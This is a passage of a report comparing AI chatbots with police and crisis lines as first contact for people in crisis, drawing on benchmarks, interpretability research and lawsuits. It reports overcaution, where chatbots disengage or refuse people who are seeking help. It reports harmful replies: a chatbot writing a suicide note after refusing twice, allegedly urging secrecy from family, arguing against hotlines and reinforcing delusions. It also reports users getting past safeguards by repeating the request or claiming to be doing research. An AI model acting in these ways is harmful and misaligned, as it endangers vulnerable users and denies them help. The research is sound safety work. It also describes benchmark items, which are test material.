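The opposite could also happen. OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users are suicidal makes unmet need harder to ignore. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside argued that chatbot companies should put part of their funding into services like 988, so that people are available to take direct handoffs.

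### Harms that come with the tool

According to a 2026 research review, *Mental health and routine police work*, officers often felt that arrest or detention was the only way left to resolve a crisis when mental health services were slow to respond or absent. In England and Wales, police came to see one of their detention powers as a "suicide prevention strategy".

Chatbots harm people through what they say. Stanford SPIRALS, a university research team, ran tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots and analysed the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. The team found that chatbots do not reliably respond well to people in crisis and can encourage delusions. Nineteen people who came forward can't show how common such harm is, but their logs show that it occurs outside the laboratory. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, the journalist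 Naomi Nix (2026) reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help, which is a milder failure.

Too much caution can also do harm. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies, fearing lawsuits, have built some major chatbots to disengage from users in crisis. A teenager who confides in someone for the first time and gets a stock helpline message may feel dismissed and not try again. The argument rests on experience and ethics, not on a trial, but it fits the testimonies of people frustrated by repeated helpline suggestions.

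The comparison holds here, though it is better for predicting the kind of harm than the amount. A death in a police encounter leaves a public record, but a damaging chatbot conversation stays in a private log unless somebody opens it.

### Sending people to somebody better

Police history gives less support than one might expect to the idea that crisis work should go to people trained for it. Thacher's main example is drunkenness, which accounted for over a third of all US arrests in the 1960s. Many states decriminalised it and paid for detoxification centres, and some places sent out vans to collect drunk people who were willing to come.

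The vans reached more people and offered them better services, but they had little effect on police work, because the defiant and belligerent people police had been dealing with did not get in. Staff at the centres often refused to admit combative people or called the police about them. Officers kept arresting such people, now for disorderly conduct. The reformers thought they were moving the whole problem, but they had moved only the easier part. Thacher concludes that police are a "residual institution", left with the part of each problem that others cannot handle.

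The same thing could happen to a chatbot that sends everyone to 988. Users willing to talk to a counsellor would go, and would probably be better off, while those who opened the chatbot to avoid talking to a stranger would remain. The police are left with people who refuse help and may need restraining, but these users refuse human contact and may well accept help from the chatbot itself. This gives its designers an option that the van drivers did not have.

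Most published recommendations still favor routing people in crisis to human help. According to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), researchers have largely advised using AI to assist clinicians and not as a crisis resource. Many people in acute distress use general-purpose chatbots anyway.

### Who makes contact, and what the responder can do

Police usually learn of a crisis from someone other than the person in it, such as a relative, a neighbour or a hospital. Gillooly and Thacher argue that the 911 system reduced "the public" to "the caller", whose wishes count for more than those of the person the call is about. Much of police reform is meant to protect that person from the police response the caller has started.

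With a chatbot, the person seeking help is normally the person in crisis. That makes consent simpler, but it means there is usually no witness. The chatbot has only the user's account, which may be deluded or understate the danger, and other people may never learn of the conversation. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

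A chatbot also cannot detain anyone, so the main aim of much police reform, reducing arrests and force, has no direct counterpart. Some people may turn to chatbots partly because they cannot use force. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* quotes an anonymous commenter who credited ChatGPT with saving their life and valued being able to say they were suicidal without somebody calling the police. One comment is weak evidence of how many people feel this way. Still, a company that connected its chatbot to police dispatch would add the police involvement this user wanted to avoid.

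Bittner's officers settled the situation and left, while a chatbot can keep talking for hours, and many can draw on a record of earlier conversations. In principle, a chatbot could provide the follow-up that the officers left out. It can also reinforce a false belief night after night, which an officer on a half-hour visit could hardly do.

Police and chatbot companies also have opposite incentives when it comes to handing people off. Thacher writes that police leaders would gladly turn mental health calls over to someone else. A chatbot company gains from use, and an opinion article in Undark (2025) argues that companies optimise their systems to keep people talking. But companies also have a reason to hand users off, the fear of lawsuits that Kaveladze and colleagues describe. Neither motive has much to do with what the user needs, so a company acting on them would keep some people who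 should be referred elsewhere and send away others who should stay.

Chatbots could also be changed much faster than police departments. Crisis Intervention Teams, a programme that trains police officers to calm people in crisis and connect them to treatment, began in Memphis more than three decades ago. Thacher reports that it now operates in more than 3,000 North American police departments, each of which had to train its own officers. A chatbot company can change how its chatbot responds in every conversation with one update. This makes it much easier both to correct a mistake and to make one everywhere at once. It would also make the effects of a change harder to study, since researchers learn about police reform largely by comparing cities that have changed with cities that haven't. To keep a comparison group, a company would have to stagger its update on purpose.

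Finally, few people in crisis want to stay with a police officer, but many may want to stay with a chatbot, and a handoff can feel to them like being turned away. Kaveladze and colleagues would let users continue the conversation when they see the chatbot as their best available resource, while telling them plainly that trained people are more reliable.

### Teachers, social media and emergency departments

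Writers looking for a precedent for chatbots often choose a gentler one than the police. Kaveladze and colleagues propose "community helpers", the teachers, religious leaders and peers who learn to recognise warning signs, respond with sympathy and connect people to care. They quote a 1971 description of this approach as "against formal referral as a standard operating procedure", because helpers are meant to work with the routes that troubled people already take. A chatbot following this model would ask about risk, stay engaged, and perhaps let the user practise a call to a crisis line.

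Comparing chatbots to people such as teachers works better than comparing them to police in one important way, because people choose whom to confide in. It works worse in another, because a teacher knows the pupil, works in the same town and will notice if the pupil is missing. The paper also acknowledges that a companion chatbot that has spent months playing a zany alien friend can neither drop the character abruptly nor stay in it. Several of its authors have worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot, and two work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention. Both companies would benefit from the proposal, though that doesn't refute it.

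Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, come closest to rejecting the reasoning from police to chatbots altogether. They call chatbots "first aid" and oppose giving them clinical duties or duties to report users. They cite social media as a precedent, arguing that platforms under regulatory pressure restricted or banned discussion of suicide, and that the people having those conversations moved to places with less oversight and support. They give no figures for this displacement, so it is more a warning than a finding. The "first aid" label also has a problem, since a first-aider normally supports someone until professional help arrives, and in a chat no such help may be coming.

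Emergency departments are a useful contrast because the law defines their role. Since 1986, federal law has required nearly every US hospital with one to examine anyone who comes in and to stabilise those with an emergency condition, whether or not they can pay. The departments remain crowded and often ill-suited to psychiatric crises, but a patient they turn away can cite the law the hospital broke.

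### One disclosure, three first contacts

Suppose a 30-year-old man who lives with his father says at two in the morning that he does not want to be here tomorrow.

If a son in crisis tells his father, the father may call 911. The call-taker gets an address, a callback number, and a witness who can say whether there is a weapon in the house. Transform911's *Transforming 911 Report* explains that call-takers in most places can choose only between police, fire and ambulance, so many calls go to the police by default. Somebody will reach the house, but the son did not ask for them, and officers may be able to take him for psychiatric evaluation against his will. He may decide never to tell his father anything like this again.

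If a man in crisis calls 988 himself, a counsellor asks him directly about his intentions and helps him get through the night. He chose the conversation, and in most cases nobody comes to the house. If the counsellor believes he is in immediate danger and he refuses help, the centre can have police or an ambulance sent without his agreement, which crisis lines call active rescue. Miers and Yeh note that the Lifeline treats the police as a last resort, but the possibility that they will come still keeps some people from calling. Chin (2024), in a law review note on the Lifeline, argues that police must be removed from behavioural health responses altogether.

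If he types it to a chatbot, he gets a reply within seconds. In an article for Police1, a news site for police, a former dispatcher imagines a chatbot answering almost the same message with kind words, a breathing exercise and perhaps a list of crisis resources. The article also explains why the chatbot can't simply call 911. The company often has no address reliable enough to send anyone to, and it would have to find the right local call centre. It may have no phone number for the dispatcher to call back, and it would sometimes mistake dark humour or a song lyric for a suicide note.

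In 2026 OpenAI added a way for ChatGPT to contact a trusted person the user has named. But Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, reports that someone already in crisis may find it hard to set up. Without a trusted contact, a user may talk until four in the morning and fall asleep calmer, or may just stop typing, and the chatbot can't tell which happened.

The man's father is asleep in the next room, and the skilled officers Bittner described would have started with him. A chatbot can't knock on the father's door, but even without knowing the address, it can ask whether anyone else is at home and help the man work out what to say when he wakes his father.

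## How chatbots respond to simulated people in crisis

Observers learned how police respond to crises by riding along in patrol cars. Researchers can't observe private chats this way, and it would be wrong to try out an untested chatbot on people in crisis. They therefore simulate people in crisis and grade the chatbot's replies.

Researchers were testing how chatbots respond to simulated people in crisis long before ChatGPT. Miner and colleagues reported in 2016 that smartphone assistants responded inconsistently to statements about suicide and partner violence. Today's chatbots do much better, and the newer tests are harder. Together, these tests cover every step of a crisis response except follow-up.

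### How the tests work

Some researchers test chatbots on real posts from forums where people write about suicide or abuse. Others have clinicians write the user's messages in advance, so that every chatbot answers the same ones. But a scripted user can't get angry at a poor reply or open up after a good one, so researchers also give a second language model the profile of a person in crisis and have it play that person for up to 20 or 30 turns.

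Because a test may produce tens of thousands of replies, clinicians usually write the marking scheme and a language model applies it. To check the model's marking, researchers have clinicians mark a sample and compare the results, often on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the two tests that report such figures, clinicians agree with one another at 0.64 and 0.77, and model judges agree with the clinicians at 0.73 and 0.81. The models are therefore about as consistent with clinicians as clinicians are with each other. Their higher figures don't show that they are better judges, partly because those comparisons use a majority verdict, of either models or clinicians, and a majority smooths out individual quirks.

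### What clinicians want in a reply

The most detailed test of individual replies is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. *DistressBench* tested 25 models from ten developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, including situations such as early suicidal thoughts, psychosis, grief and the aftermath of an attempt. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others.

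Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 criteria for a good reply, and each criterion has a weight from 1 to 20. A language model drafted most of the lists from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 more. Three language models judge whether a reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides. A conversation's score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all its criteria.

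Suppose the man who lives with his father types that he doesn't want to be here tomorrow. A clinician has set three criteria for the reply: it should recognise that he may be suicidal (12 points), show compassion (8) and name a specific service such as 988 (20). A reply that meets the first two but only suggests "talking to someone" earns 12 + 8 = 20 of the 40 points, or 50%.

That reply also counts toward what Rein and colleagues call the recognition-action gap. Among conversations in which the model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, the gap is the share in which it missed at least one criterion about services or safety steps. A kind reply that gave the 988 number but treated the man as merely tired would score 28 out of 40, or 70%, but would not count toward the gap because the chatbot had not recognised the crisis.

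The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Replies that clinicians wrote or edited as examples scored 98.7%, so the criteria can be met. But the clinicians had the list in front of them and the models did not, which makes 98.7% a ceiling rather than an estimate of how a counsellor would do in a live chat. Scores were much higher for avoiding harm than for calming the user:

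| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Naming suitable services | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation (practical steps to reduce the distress) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

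The bottom row, disclaimers, matters least. The language model drafted every list from a set of options that included disclaimers, whether or not the situation called for one, and they carry only about 5% of the weight. The 46% for de-escalation is more serious, because a chatbot can calm someone by talk alone. The models did not do noticeably better as the danger grew, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting on it.

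### How serious the recognition-action gap is

Across all the models, replies met every recognition criterion in 36,337 scored conversations, but in 12,824 of those (35.3%) they missed a criterion about services or safety steps. That share was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

Chatbots still directed suicidal users to human help in most of the conversations behind the 35.3% failure rate. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations, using a language model to code them and checking a sample by hand. In 94.5%, the chatbot offered some route to human help, and in 77% it named a crisis line or an emergency service. It usually failed by making a general suggestion where the clinician wanted a particular service or safety step. In the other 5.5%, it offered no route at all, which works out at about 2% of all the conversations in which the model recognised the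 crisis.

The gap also leaves out about a third of the eligible conversations, in which models failed at least one recognition criterion. Some of those replies may have been good, since clinicians disagreed most about recognition. One clinician would accept a reply that acted on the danger without naming it, while another wanted the danger named.

Clinicians read a sample of replies and said whether they would send each one. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for those they would not send. Because this difference is small and clinicians barely agreed on which replies to send, a higher overall score is only weak evidence of a better reply.

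Length may also explain part of Muse Spark 1.2's lead. Its median reply was 747 words, against 320 for the typical model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. A statistical adjustment for length moves it from first place to seventh, but the adjustment probably overcorrects, because naming a crisis line or planning for safety takes words. A conflict of interest is also possible, since Meta, which makes the model, bought 49% of Scale AI, which ran the test, in 2025. However, the model still came first, by nearly the same margin, when the researchers regraded the replies with three judges from other companies.

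To find out why models leave things out, Rein and colleagues showed 22 models replies of their own that had missed a criterion, each next to a reply that met it, and asked which was the better message. For 85% of the weight lost, the model didn't pick the reply that met the criterion, but could identify it when given the criterion. Most omissions therefore happened even though the model could tell the difference, possibly because it judged replies by a different standard from the clinicians'. The clinicians' standard isn't automatically the right one. Some people who had turned to ChatGPT in a crisis complained that it kept sending them to a helpline, and a reply that did so would often score better on the clinicians' criteria.

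### Asking about the danger

Skilled police officers and crisis counsellors find out how dangerous a situation is before they decide what to do. For a chatbot, this means asking the user, which was chatbots' weakest step in two other tests.

The US mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, an open test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared VERA-MH's automatic ratings with those of clinicians. Language models played ten characters with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, talked supportively and kept within the limits of an AI. The worst behaviour on a dimension decides its rating, even if the rest of the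 conversation is good.

Clinicians gave the top rating, "best practice", 30.7% of the time and the lowest, "high potential for harm", 23.9% of the time. In half of the 90 conversations, the model judge gave the lowest rating for asking about risk, because the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. According to the same judge, a chatbot shared information about methods in only two conversations. The chatbots mostly failed by offering sympathy without asking about risk.

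Those models are now old. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe the current version of VERA-MH, which has 100 characters, including ten with no suicide risk to catch chatbots that treat everyone as at risk. Unlike a user with a fixed script, the simulated user can also end the chat. The developers told the model playing the user to do so when it no longer expected anything useful from the chatbot, and many of the simulated users left in apparent frustration.

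*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more favourable picture of newer models. The study ran 200 invented cases through 33 models in 125 configurations, each a combination of model, instructions and reasoning setting. In conversations of up to 20 turns, the simulated users disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes several at once. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100, and the strongest models still performed well when the danger was imminent.

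The exception was risk exploration, which means finding out how immediate the danger is, what is driving it and what might protect the person. Configurations averaged 79.9 on it, with a range of 22.1 to 93.1, compared with an average of 99.8 on clinical judgement. Weaker chatbots fail at risk exploration on both K-Bench and VERA-MH, but the K-Bench results show that the best ones can now ask about risk.

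The tests rank models differently. Claude Fable 5 had the highest K-Bench score for handling risk but scored 69.4% on DistressBench, slightly below the median. K-Bench gives a chatbot credit for gathering information over a long conversation and does not penalise it for steps it had no time to reach. DistressBench scores only the last reply and requires it to name a specific service. Someone choosing a chatbot for a crisis service would need to know which of these matters more, which the scores don't show.

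### Crises other than suicide

Most chatbot tests concern suicide. The main exception besides K-Bench is *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025). Four mental health professionals labelled each of its 600 Reddit posts for seven kinds of crisis: active suicidal thoughts, passive ones (a wish to be dead without a plan), self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment, and child abuse or endangerment. The labels also distinguish ongoing crises from past ones, because a woman whose partner is hitting her needs different help from one who left an abusive partner years ago.

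The researchers then asked 15 models to label the posts. Claude Sonnet 4 got every label right for 82% of them, GPT-5 did almost as well, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 50%. A majority vote of three leading models raised the figure to 84.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 date from 2025. The test covered only recognition, so it doesn't show how a chatbot would reply to the woman whose partner is hitting her.

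K-Bench includes replies to domestic violence, which had the lowest average score of its four kinds of risk, 88.9 compared with 92.3 for self-harm. The difference is modest, but some configurations scored as low as 51.

Neither test covers sudden homelessness or calls from frantic relatives, the kind of contact that did most to bring police into crisis work. Byun and colleagues told their labellers to ignore what posters said about other people, and the simulated users in the other tests are also the people in crisis. There is therefore little evidence of how well a chatbot would help a woman whose brother hasn't slept for four days.

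### Companion chatbots

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) compared companion chatbots with general-purpose ones. Most of the team works for IMDA, the Singapore government body that regulates media and digital technology. They tested the products that the public uses, with whatever instructions the companies had added, whereas the tests above mostly used the underlying models directly.

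A language model played six characters, among them a teenager and an elderly widow, first with suicidal thoughts and then with an explicit plan. At each stage, each character held ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbots, 960 in all. Four were companion chatbots, namely Replika and three Character.AI personas (a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader). The other four were Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A model judge flagged harmful behaviours in each reply, such as the chatbot agreeing that things are hopeless, presenting itself as a substitute for professional care, or encouraging the user to act.

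The judge flagged five or more harmful behaviours in 77% to 93% of conversations with the companion chatbots, compared with 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. The rate was highest for the character presented as a therapist, though users who choose it are presumably looking for something safer than the bully character. The companions were fairly warm, giving about 60% as much non-judgmental listening as the general-purpose chatbots when users had suicidal thoughts, but they rarely referred anyone to help (5.4% against 82.9%).

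General-purpose chatbots can also be unsafe. Grok 4.3 recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations, but 82.5% of its conversations had five or more harmful flags, about the same share as for the companion chatbots. When the user had a plan, every conversation had at least five. These results are the clearest evidence that a chatbot can recognise a crisis and still respond harmfully.

The researchers had six experts approve the definitions of harmful behaviour, but they report no check of whether the judge applied those definitions to the conversations as clinicians would. The differences between the chatbots are large enough that a good deal of marking error would not erase them, but the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

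The other weakness affects the finding that Character.AI fully recognised the crisis in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts but only 17% to 28% of those about a plan. Under the scoring rules, a chatbot that misses a single message about a plan can't be scored as fully recognising the crisis. Those messages appear mainly in conversations about a plan, so the rule must cause some of the drop. The rate also fell for Claude Sonnet 5, the least harmful chatbot in the test, from 100% to 77%.

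Judging by these results, companion chatbots respond to crises far worse than most general-purpose chatbots do. People in crisis may also use companion chatbots less often, since most of those who described their own crises to Ajmani and colleagues had used ChatGPT.

### Short and long conversations

A person in crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours. In DistressBench, models averaged 74.2% when the user sent one message and 68.5% when the user sent several. Chatbots may get worse as a conversation goes on, or the longer conversations may be harder. The researchers tried to find out which by having clinicians rate the safety of each message in turn, but dropped the attempt because the clinicians agreed hardly better than chance.

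Grading only the final reply may also explain part of the difference. In about a fifth of the longer conversations that Rein and colleagues examined from the gap, the chatbot had earlier suggested a way to get help but left it out of its final reply. The user could still scroll up to it, but someone whose distress is growing may need to hear it again.

Much longer conversations are more concerning. Scale AI recruited testers to provoke failures in one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and 18 ended with at least one serious violation. In 15 the chatbot went along with the user during a crisis, in ten it encouraged emotional dependence, and in ten it reinforced delusions. Ordinary users aren't trying to make a chatbot fail, but a lonely or delusional person may push a conversation in the same direction without meaning to. The chat logs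 that Stanford SPIRALS collected contain real examples of chatbots encouraging delusions.

Chatbots do not always respond worse as a conversation gets longer. The best models in K-Bench still performed well over 20 turns, and some conversations ended before they could finish, because the user disclosed a second danger while the chatbot was still asking about the first. None of the tests follows the same simulated person over days or weeks, although some of the heaviest users are among the people most likely to be in difficulty.

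### Why recognising a crisis is not enough

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots often still mishandled a crisis when they were told that they were dealing with one. The researchers gave eight models about 3,200 real social media posts about suicide and self-harm in four versions: the post alone, the post with labels for the signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm in it, the post with a response protocol written by clinicians, and the post with both. A model judge then recorded whether each reply refused to engage and whether it had any of 29 faults, such as ignoring what the person had said or giving wrong information.

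The labels made models less likely to refuse but did not make their replies reliably safer. On the largest set of posts, the share of faulty replies rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 39% to 57%. Some models stopped overlooking the distress but began recommending unreliable services or disproportionate emergency measures. The clinicians' protocol worked much better. On its own, it significantly cut the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, and with the labels added, the share on the largest set fell to between 2% and 3%. Unlike the labels, the protocol told models what to do at each level of concern.

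The researchers then looked at what happens inside the models. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and earlier work had shown that these numbers tend to shift in a particular direction when the model refuses a request. Researchers find this direction by averaging the numbers for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Goel and colleagues left everything about suicide and self-harm out of this calculation, but the direction they found still predicted which suicidal posts two of the models would refuse to answer. The mechanism that makes a model refuse a dangerous request can apparently also make it turn away a person asking for help.

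In Llama 3.1 8B, removing that direction cut refusals from 34% to almost none on a set of posts chosen to include many that the model refused. But faulty replies rose from 48% to 72%, and the replies mentioned suicide less often. When the researchers restored part of the refusal in the other model, Phi-4-mini, while keeping the clinicians' protocol, its replies stayed nearly free of faults. The protocol must therefore do more than stop the model from refusing.

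These experiments on the models' internals used two small models, and larger ones may work differently. The same team produced both the protocol and the list of faults, so the gains may partly reflect a close match between the instructions and the test. In K-Bench, general instructions to behave therapeutically raised the average score for handling risk by only 0.11 points out of 100, and they helped weak models most. Extra reasoning time did not help on average either. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded in *Between Help and Harm* that a model's crisis replies depend more on safety training and engineering than on its size.

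Software around a model can also block its replies. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user grew steadily more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. The cause was probably a filter that reacted to hostile language rather than to danger. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they reached the model, so people using Anthropic's own app may never encounter it. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned empty replies in 1.7% of attempts. A test that rewards refusals would have counted all of these empty replies as safe.

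### How real the simulated people are

Most of these tests use simulated people, and clinicians found some of them unconvincing. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians gave the simulated users a median of 3 out of 5 for how realistically they communicated and noted that the users tended to repeat themselves. The developers wrote some users to hint at suicidal thoughts and others to state them plainly, but clinicians' ratings of how openly a user spoke matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. This mismatch matters because chatbots have the most trouble recognizing hints.

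Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated users' language with that of 50 real users of a mental health chatbot and found substantial overlap. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison covers only users who were not in crisis.

Another limit is that clinicians disagree with each other. In the VERA-MH study, pairs of clinicians gave different ratings about a quarter of the time, most often when one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". In K-Bench, clinicians agreed on the level of suicide risk in only 65.7% of comparisons, and most disagreements were over whether the risk was high or imminent. That rating often determines whether a person is given a phone number or sent an ambulance. A chatbot company that followed one clinician's advice exactly could still fail another's test.

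DistressBench, VERA-MH and K-Bench are also in English, and the first two assume American services. The American crisis number, 988, doesn't help a user in Manchester. Liao and colleagues' characters come from Singapore and mix English with other languages, but there are only six of them. Most of the tests also leave out what a company builds around the model, such as a banner with a crisis number or a way to alert someone the user trusts, so they may understate the help a real user sees.

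Most importantly, no test records what the person does next, because the person is simulated. A reply that names 988 gets 20 points whether or not the man would call.

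## What individual deaths and lawsuits can show

Tests with simulated users can't show what a person does after a chat ends. A real user may call a helpline, tell a parent or die. After a death, the conversation sometimes becomes public, and outsiders can follow the crisis from the first message to the last. Most of these conversations reach the public through journalists and lawsuits. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and a settlement ends the case before a court tests them. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app company, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of 25 October 2026.

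### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old woman in NPR's report, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. Her family decided not to sue. Instead, her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR Rottenberg's ChatGPT log of nearly 1,800 pages, which NPR showed to the psychologist Ursula Whiteside. The evidence is better than in most cases because no lawyer chose the passages.

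Rottenberg had help close by. She had moved in with her parents in the autumn of 2024. Her father, who studies depression at Cornell University and has had it himself, had helped her find a therapist. She used ChatGPT mostly for recipes and job applications, but she had also given it instructions, popular on Reddit, that made it act as a therapist called Harry.

When she told the chatbot that she was having suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan, which included seeing a professional, writing a safety plan and contacting 988. That reply would probably have earned a fair score on a test such as DistressBench. Nobody knows whether she contacted 988. Reiley thinks the advice was easy to ignore because so much of it came as bullet points.

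Whiteside mainly criticizes the chatbot for what it failed to ask. A therapist would have started with the suicidal thoughts, asking what they had been like that day and what had happened just before they came. The chatbot also never explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist, so it couldn't help her find a way to do it. It refused twice to write her suicide note, then wrote one the third time.

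Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have spilled over into her relationships with real people, and that her daughter "might be alive today". This is the most serious charge against a chatbot as first contact, because it means that confiding in one can relieve the pressure to tell somebody who could act. It is also plausible that her daughter would have stayed silent without ChatGPT, since Reiley and Whiteside both describe a successful woman who was deeply ashamed of falling apart. The log can't show which is true, because it contains only what she told the chatbot.

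Her parents learned of the conversations about six months after her death, when her best friend asked to look through her laptop, Reiley told RNZ in *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*. If police had come to the house, her parents would at least have known that something was wrong.

### What OpenAI's software flagged

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50% confidence, including 23 above 90%. By their account, the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, but a photograph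 of his preparations that Adam sent on the day he died scored 0%.

The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems never acted on the flags or stopped a conversation with Adam, although ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book. When he wrote that he wanted someone in his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, they allege, the chatbot urged him to keep it hidden and confide in the chatbot instead. If that is accurate, the chatbot discouraged the handoff to family that he was asking for.

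By April Adam was exchanging at least 300 messages a day with ChatGPT, so 20 flags a week would be about one message in a hundred. Someone checking messages one at a time could miss a pattern that a count over months would reveal. The complaint is less clear about whether OpenAI ever did such a count, because it describes what the company could have done. It states that OpenAI's software could analyse whole conversations and that this "would have revealed" the warning signs. The complaint also states that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but that count may include the times it told him to contact a suicide hotline.

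OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to the filing, the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. He also told it that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored, according to MLex (2025). OpenAI argued that Adam had tried to get around its safeguards and that other people had failed to respond to obvious signs of distress. In an NBC News report reposted by 1001rss as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, Edelson replied that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else".

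OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not see them. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

Both accounts can be largely true. The software could have flagged 377 messages and the chatbot could have recommended help more than 100 times, and the parties would still disagree about whether the chatbot caused the death. OpenAI's defence also matters for the question of first contact because, by its account, a 16-year-old received more than 100 cold referrals and still died. This is strong evidence that repeating a referral can fail, since the company had every reason to present those referrals in the best light.

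OpenAI also admitted, in a blog post published on the day the Raines sued, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", but it has not admitted that this affected Adam. His parents also cite test results that OpenAI published for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It scored 100% on refusing to give self-harm instructions in tests with a single message and 73.5% in tests with several. This fits the laboratory finding that chatbots tend to do worse in longer conversations.

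The failure is clearer than how to fix it. The Raines object that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse such conversations with an instruction to stay in them, while Kaveladze and colleagues object to chatbots that disengage. Ending the conversation would have spared Adam the harmful replies but would not have alerted his parents.

### A companion, and a chatbot that argued against hotlines

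Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide. He had been having sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*, according to Fortune (2026). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the chatbot's maker, and Google, which had hired the start-up's founders. LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) reports that her lawyers' main complaint was that the product had few if any ways to protect him or to tell an adult how often he used it and what he said. Garcia also alleged that the chatbot presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist.

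To send the boy to an adult, the chatbot would have had to stop playing the character he came to talk to. Garcia's account fits the tests by Liao and colleagues, in which companion chatbots rarely referred suicidal users to help. But her account has not been tested at trial. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her suit, along with others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) and, according to Fortune, contained no admission of liability.

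A later suit makes a more direct allegation about referral. Kristie Carrier, a Canadian mother, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter Alice, who had used GPT-4o, according to *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, a case page by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents the family. The suit alleges that Alice told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review. It also alleges that the chatbot criticised crisis hotlines and urged her to keep talking to it, according to Reuters' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Unlike failing to mention a hotline, arguing against hotlines could put a user off a service she might otherwise have tried. The only evidence so far that ChatGPT did this to Alice is her family's complaint.

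A British inquest in March 2026 provided less partisan evidence (The Guardian, 2026). The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, had read the exchanges between ChatGPT and a user who later died by suicide. He noted that the chatbot's replies expressed some concern about the user's reasons for asking, but that "it certainly doesn't stop the conversation". The user got past this by saying he was doing research. People can also lie to counsellors, but a counsellor who doubts an answer can ask again.

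### A man who contacted 988

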